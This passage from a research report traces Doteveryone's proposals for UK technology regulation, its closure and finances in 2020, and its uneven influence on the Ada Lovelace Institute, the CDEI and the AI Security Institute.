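| Closing gaps in regulation | Recommends new powers to Parliament | Recommends new powers, and can instruct regulators to act |
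| Expertise | Specialists whom all regulators can use | A centre of expertise, and investigators whom regulators can consult |
| Looking ahead | Leads the work and helps regulators do their own | Looks for new risks and gaps in regulation |
| Evidence | Research, with a power to demand information from companies | Surveys of public attitudes, and advice to Parliament and government |
| Public information | Guidance and campaigns | Raising awareness |
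| Complaints | Audits companies, mediates disputes and supports collective action | None |

The Office would have had powers only over companies, and the Authority only over regulators. This reflects a disagreement about what was wrong. Doteveryone thought regulators lacked expertise and the public lacked a way to complain. The committee agreed about expertise but was more worried about fragmented regulation, so it wanted a body that could tell a regulator to deal with a problem. The regulators' chief executives would have sat on the Authority's board with independent members, and the Authority would have reported to a Cabinet Office minister and, every quarter, to Parliament.

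The Authority's power to instruct regulators would have helped with targeted adverts, where the ICO already had powers it could use, but not with social media content, where no regulator could act until Parliament gave it the power. The government therefore had good reason to legislate for a duty of care first, whatever it decided about coordination.

The power to instruct also affects whether a new body is useful in a field that already has many. A body that can only advise gives regulators another organisation to consult, while one that can decide who deals with a problem may save them work, though it also makes them somewhat less independent.

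### The government's answer

The government replied to the committee in May 2019. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee's report*, describes the planned duty of care and its regulator but does not mention the Digital Authority. Peers pressed the minister, Lord Ashton, on the Authority in a debate on 12 June (Hansard, *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)*, 2019). He agreed that regulators needed coordination and said the CDEI would do some of the forward-looking work proposed for the Authority. But he worried that setting up a new body would take too long when some harms needed immediate attention. When Lord Stevenson looked doubtful, Ashton said the government was considering the idea and would consider it further.

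### Redress without an ombudsman

Neither the Lords committee nor the government planned to settle individual disputes. Doteveryone had begun working on the problem with Resolver, a free online complaints service, and its *Yes To Redress!* (2018) describes their first public meeting on it, held in December 2018. Doteveryone's *Seeking redress in the online world* (2019) reported that 92% of people wanted a single place to find their digital rights, and only 28% felt they knew where to look. This shows a demand for information, which is easier to provide than mediation.

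The results came in May 2020, the month Doteveryone announced its closure. *Better Redress for the Digital Age* (Massey, Pope and colleagues, 2020) described a working prototype called the Online Resolution Service. Users answered eight questions about what had gone wrong, and the service explained their rights and sent the complaint to the right place, usually the company but sometimes a regulator or the police. It would email them a few weeks later to check whether anyone had resolved the problem. Charities could write the advice for their own subjects and would receive figures on the complaints.

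Massey and colleagues found that people often wanted to vent their frustration, regain trust in the service or stop the same thing happening to others, rather than get money. The team therefore asked the future regulator to judge how companies handled complaints, without prescribing the outcomes. It suggested, for example, that companies put the complaints link where problems occur, tell people what will happen next and publish data on the issues raised. The team tested the prototype with members of the public and charities, but because of the pandemic it could speak to only one small technology company. The tests could not show whether companies would resolve more complaints.

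The new plan was also more modest than the 2018 plan. Massey and colleagues thought the number of complaints would quickly overwhelm a traditional ombudsman. They looked instead to "super-complainants", organisations with a right to bring widespread problems to a regulator. The consumer group Which? had used this right to complain that most rail passengers did not know they could claim compensation for delays. Under the new plan, charities would collect unresolved disputes and pass on those that formed a pattern or raised a new question of principle. Someone with an ordinary, one-off dispute might get good advice but no ruling. Doteveryone still supported the Office, but its research had given reason to doubt that any single body could mediate so many disputes.

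### The DRCF and the 2021 inquiry

Regulators began to coordinate without a new authority. In February 2020, Doteveryone's *Response to Competition and Markets Authority Consultation* (2020) urged the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to look ahead jointly with other regulators, share data and set up joint investigations. Five months later the CMA formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with Ofcom and the ICO, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. Doteveryone did not necessarily prompt this, since the Lords committee and a government-commissioned review of digital competition had also called for coordination.

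When the Lords committee returned to the subject in late 2021, the DRCF told it that a Digital Authority was unnecessary. The DRCF said it could use its members' existing expertise, whereas another body would require more coordination and compete for scarce staff. The technology minister, Chris Philp, said the forum had also been much quicker to set up than a statutory body would have been.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) "a small step in the right direction". The forum had no independent chair and could not overrule a member when regulators' aims conflicted. Strong encryption, for example, protects privacy but can make it harder to protect children. The Children's Commissioner was not a member. The committee recommended turning the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the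 power to direct its members, and setting up a joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise it. It also conceded that a shortage of skilled staff might make the Digital Authority it had originally proposed difficult to achieve, at least in the short term.

Coldicutt, by then running the research company Careful Industries, gave evidence on 16 November 2021. She was a non-executive at Ofcom but said she was not speaking for it. She argued that the online safety bill concentrated on content when the real problem was the business model. If a company makes money by keeping people on its site for longer, she reasoned, rules about one kind of harmful post will only push it to find other ways to keep them there. She noted that technology companies often write down objectives for each new feature and test them only against potential value to shareholders. Regulators could ask to see these objectives,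 though she did not expect companies to cooperate.

This addresses the cause more directly than removing posts does, but it would be hard to turn into law. The makers of a language-learning app and a gambling site may both want people to return every day, so a regulator would still have to show which aims cause harm. Coldicutt called the DRCF a useful administrative body but said the public "still need a front door for redress", which the DRCF might eventually provide if it took in more regulators and different skills.

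### What exists in 2026

The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, made Ofcom the regulator and set specific duties instead of one general duty of care. Social media companies and search engines must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, and protect children from harmful material. They must also provide easy-to-use complaints procedures, and Ofcom can fine them if they do not. Social media companies have to consider how their business model affects these risks, which goes a little way towards what Coldicutt wanted, but the Act does not regulate the business model itself.

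The DRCF still coordinates regulators, and Parliament does not appear to have given it the statutory powers the Lords wanted. Its members share expertise and look ahead together, which covers part of the Office's first function, but no one has the job of reviewing every regulator's powers. Ofcom does some of the work of informing the public and policymakers. It publishes research on online harm and can demand information from the companies it regulates, though not about all the technologies Doteveryone had in mind.

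Redress is the one function that no body has yet taken on. Ofcom does not settle individual complaints. The Act allows eligible organisations to bring super-complaints, much as Massey and colleagues wanted, and lets ministers require the largest platforms to offer independent dispute resolution, a power they do not appear to have used. The mortgage customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone whose report of harassment a platform has wrongly dismissed would usually have to go to court. In its response to Ofcom's work plan, FIPR (2026), a think tank on information policy, asked for a fast-track way for individuals and informed organisations to alert regulators, with a named person responsible for each case and a deadline for replying. That would help regulators notice problems sooner, but the person who reported the harassment would still have no one to rule on their complaint.

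## Why Doteveryone closed, and what later AI bodies took from it

Doteveryone presented its closure in May 2020 as a sign of success, but its accounts show that it was also running out of money. Its research went to the Ada Lovelace Institute and its tools for product teams to the Open Data Institute (ODI). The government bodies that later worked on AI took much less from Doteveryone.

### The official explanation

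In its closing statement of 28 May 2020, Doteveryone said that the conversation about technology's effects on society had become mainstream and "a vibrant landscape of organisations" was now questioning and shaping those effects. Lane Fox said that starting up gets a lot of hype in technology but "stopping can be important too". Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called the charity's founding prescient because it came before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

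Laura James, who had worked with the charity for four and a half years, gave much the same account on her blog, in *Weeknotes*. She wrote that staff had often said they would close Doteveryone when the job was done, and that by 2020 technology workers were starting to unionise, policymakers were responding and the press knew about the problems. She admitted that the job "may not be completely done". At the closing party, someone said that stopping was about serving the cause rather than the organisation.

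This explanation is partly convincing. Neither Ada nor the CDEI existed when Lane Fox gave her lecture, and by 2020 both were working on questions that Doteveryone had been early to raise. But a cause that has become popular should be easier to raise money for, and the charity did not think the work was finished. On 12 May, sixteen days before the announcement, it was still calling for an Office for Responsible Technology, according to SCL's *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020). The official account explains why Doteveryone could close without abandoning its work, but it does not explain the timing.

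### The accounts

Lane Fox came closest to a financial explanation in a passage that James quoted, where she wrote that Doteveryone, as "a small, independent charity hustling for funding", could never have continued the work in the way that Ada and the ODI could. The Charity Commission's *Financial history DOTEVERYONE* supports her account. In the table, the funds up to 2019 come from Doteveryone's annual review, and those for 2020 and 2021 are calculated by subtracting each year's spending from its income.

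| Year to 31 March | Income | Spending | Funds left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £1.95 million | £1.58 million | £638,000 |
| 2018 | £918,000 | £1.15 million | £406,000 |
| 2019 | £1.15 million | £1.11 million | £452,000 |
| 2020 | £738,000 | £1.09 million | About £99,000 |
| 2021 | £218,000 | £317,000 | About zero |

In the year to March 2020, Doteveryone's income fell by more than a third while its spending hardly changed. It used about £353,000 of its savings, and the rest would have covered less than five weeks of spending at that year's rate. It announced its closure eight weeks after the year ended. The zero balance at the end of its final year is weaker evidence of financial trouble, because a charity that closes has to spend or pass on whatever it has left.

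Income fell by about £416,000. The Omidyar Network, BT and Sage had given a total of £774,000 the year before, so losing one or two of them would explain most of the fall. The published figures do not show which funders gave less. The pandemic cannot be the main cause, since Britain's first lockdown began only eight days before the financial year ended, but the pandemic may have made new grants harder to find in the following weeks.

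The charity's activities in late 2019 and early 2020 count against another possible explanation for the fall in income, that the trustees decided to close in late 2019 and stopped looking for money. In October 2019 three new trustees joined, whose experience included charity fundraising. The same month its new commercial director, Noor Mo'alla, set out her plans in Doteveryone's *Embedding responsible technology practices in businesses* (2019). She wanted to develop new versions of the tools for product teams and to research whether responsible practice was good for business. The charity spent £113,000 on raising funds that year and set up its consultancy company in February 2020. Its trading income rose from £46,000 to £76,000, but this was far too little to make up for the lost income.

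The search for a new chief executive also appears to have failed. Doteveryone had invited applications by 2 September 2019 and planned first interviews for the middle of that month. No announcement of a permanent appointment appears to exist, and Miller was still interim chief executive when the charity closed. The trustees may have found nobody suitable, or they may have hesitated to hire someone when they were unsure they could pay a salary.

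No former employee, trustee or funder appears to have publicly given another reason, such as a dispute over strategy. Doteveryone most likely closed because a lack of funding forced it to, or nearly did, and the growth of other organisations made the decision easier to accept. Lane Fox's remark about "hustling for funding" suggests that she saw it similarly.

### What Ada and the ODI took over

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018, while Doteveryone was still operating. Ada therefore became the custodian of Doteveryone's research but not the organisation's successor. The two had already worked together in September 2018, when they helped to run Society in the Loop Live, an event where more than 30 speakers discussed how technology affected justice, poverty and democracy.

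In Doteveryone's final report, Kind promised that Ada would keep the charity's website available and "take forward" the *People, Power and Technology* research into public attitudes. Ada has kept the website available, and a notice on the front page names Ada as its maintainer.

The Open Data Institute took over TechTransformed, which consisted of consequence scanning and Product Principles, a method for building products that match an organisation's mission and values. It planned to combine consequence scanning with its own toolkits, including the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet for spotting ethical problems in the use of data. The two complement each other. If a council wanted software to rank tenants' repair requests, for example, the canvas would help it examine how it collected and shared tenants' messages, and consequence scanning would help with how the ranking affected tenants.

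Doteveryone did not name anyone to continue its campaign for an Office for Responsible Technology. Ada and the ODI were free to take up the idea, but neither had committed to doing so. This was a loss, because persuading a government to create a public body can take years. The charity's 39 current and former staff dispersed, and the Charity Commission removed it from the register on 26 August 2022 (*Governance DOTEVERYONE*).

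### Whether the attitudes research continued

The Ada Lovelace Institute went on surveying the public, but about AI and with new questions. For its first national survey on AI, it worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to question more than 4,000 adults in November 2022. The two institutes published the results in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023).

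The research organisation NatCen ran the second survey in November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says the survey used a probability-based panel, whose members are chosen at random rather than volunteering. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* gives the sample as 3,513 UK residents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from the first survey, and pays particular attention to groups that surveys tend to miss, including people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people.

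In the second survey, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. With samples this large, chance alone would very rarely produce a ten-point rise. In late 2025, Ada polled 1,928 UK adults solely on regulation. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator.

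These figures need some care because respondents can agree that regulation would be reassuring without giving anything up, and may still object if it delays a service they want. In Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, Ada argues that the polling shows a "severe misalignment" between the government's priorities and the public's. Doteveryone had similarly used its own survey to argue for its proposed Office.

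Ada's surveys improve on Doteveryone's last one by deliberately including people with few digital skills. Ada also had good reason to ask about particular uses of AI, because someone may welcome it in a cancer clinic and object to it in a police camera. But as a result, Ada's AI surveys do not show whether people still think the internet has been better for them than for society, which was Doteveryone's central finding in both 2018 and 2020. Ada kept the purpose of the research, but the series seems to have ended when Doteveryone closed.

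### Evidence of influence on Ada

The best evidence that Doteveryone influenced a later body is a document that records a handover or cites Doteveryone's work. If people moved between the two, that is weaker evidence, because they may have carried ideas in either direction. Similar ideas are weaker evidence still, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal raised the same worries at many organisations at the same time.

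Ada's debt is the best documented. Ada committed to continuing Doteveryone's attitudes research, and its head, Kind, wrote in Doteveryone's final report that Ada's work "owes a considerable debt to Doteveryone", which had helped to chart the field in which Ada was set up. But nobody would expect criticism in a farewell publication, and Kind did not name a particular idea that Ada had adopted. The commitment to continue the research is better evidence because it obliged Ada to do something.

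Imogen Parker also connected Doteveryone to Ada. She contributed to Doteveryone's 2018 green paper on regulation while working at the Nuffield Foundation, which was already setting up Ada, and she later became an associate director at Ada. Her career shows that the two organisations drew on the same small circle of people, but in this case the ideas, if anything, went from Nuffield to Doteveryone.

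### The CDEI and its successor

The government announced the CDEI in November 2017, almost a year before Doteveryone proposed the Office, so the proposal cannot have inspired the CDEI. The CDEI funded the charity, and the two also had other dealings. Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, said it was "enormously important" to have an independent assessment of what the public felt about technology.

The CDEI then began to make such assessments itself. It had run a tracker survey since 2021, and for the third round it interviewed 4,000 members of the public and another 200 digitally excluded adults, according to its *Public attitudes to data and AI*. The fourth round also combined online and telephone interviews, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's report of the same name. Doteveryone's first survey had a similar design, and the CDEI's chair knew and admired the charity's research.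 But the CDEI described its tracker as the first of its kind in the world, which gives little sign that it saw itself as continuing someone else's work. Pollsters also commonly telephone people who are not online, so the similar design is weak evidence of Doteveryone's influence.

In February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name included "responsible technology", the phrase Doteveryone had spent years promoting, and resembled the name of the Office it had wanted the CDEI to become. The resemblance was mostly in name, because the unit's job, as "adoption" suggests, was to help organisations use AI and data responsibly, and it never had the powers over companies that Doteveryone wanted for the Office. It has not existed as a single body since January 2025.

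### The AI Security Institute

The link with the AI Security Institute is weaker still. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It mainly tests the most advanced AI models for serious dangers, such as whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether people could lose control of them.

The Institute somewhat resembles what Doteveryone proposed. The charity wanted companies to examine products before releasing them, and the Office would have employed its own specialists in testing algorithms. But Doteveryone was mostly concerned with the everyday effects of ordinary products. It would have been interested in software that ranked a tenant's repair request too low, even if the software was technically crude. The Institute was a response to rapid advances in AI after Doteveryone closed,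 and nothing in the public record suggests that it borrowed from the charity or acknowledged it.

In her newsletter issue *Internet main characters, and a new home on Buttondown*, Coldicutt commented on the Institute's advertisement for someone to run technical evaluations of the risk of losing control of AI. She wrote that "it is people who make the difference" in changing or resisting a technological system, though it is tempting to think that only technical means can do so. Her examples were the Hollywood strikes and the British sub-postmasters, who organised to clear their names after the Post Office prosecuted them on the evidence of faulty accounting software.

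The sub-postmasters' case only partly supports her. Better testing might have found the faults years earlier, and the campaign could not undo the harm people had already suffered. But the Post Office went on defending the software after it had reason to doubt it, and a test does little good if the organisation ignores the results. Technical evaluation and collective action seem to be needed for different parts of the problem.

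### The leaders after Doteveryone

Of the three people who led Doteveryone in its last years, Coldicutt has stayed closest to its subject. Her company, Careful Industries, studies the social effects of technology, and she has written about how communities could take part in governing AI. Her comments on the Institute follow from her 2021 evidence to the Lords that regulators should pay more attention to companies' business models. In both cases she was more interested in who decides what a system is for than in how it performs.

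Lane Fox remained in the House of Lords and became president of the British Chambers of Commerce in 2022. She had also sat on Twitter's board since 2016, so for most of the time Doteveryone operated, its chair was a director of one of the platforms it wanted regulated. She left the board when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

Catherine Miller moved further from AI. Her biography on the University of Cambridge's Bennett School website describes her as an independent researcher, writer and consultant. It mentions her work with the National Lottery Community Fund's Emerging Futures Fund but no work on AI.

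### High and low estimates

Those who rate Doteveryone's influence highly can point out that influence on a debate is rarely documented. Officials who picked up the charity's ideas at one of its events would have had no reason to record where they came from. Supporters of this view can also point out that the charity was asking what technology did to society three years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal made the question urgent, and that it gave policymakers survey evidence when little existed. The House of Lords committee cited its proposed Office just before recommending a Digital Authority. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, said the charity was "kick-starting a crucial debate". Companies and public bodies went on using consequence scanning, and Ada acknowledged Doteveryone's influence in writing.

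There is a case that Doteveryone had little influence, because most of this evidence consists of praise for its work or efforts to preserve it. The government never created the Office, and the duty of care it adopted came from Perrin and Woods. Ada and the CDEI were both running before Doteveryone closed, and either could have surveyed the public without its example. Much of the praise appears in the charity's own publications, which naturally left out people who were unimpressed. The Cambridge Analytica scandal would have drawn public attention to technology companies even without Lane Fox's lecture.

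The low estimate of Doteveryone's influence fits the evidence better for the bodies that work on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only one documented as having drawn on Doteveryone's work, and even it replaced the survey questions it inherited. The high estimate is more convincing for consequence scanning, which organisations adopted under its own name and credited to Doteveryone.
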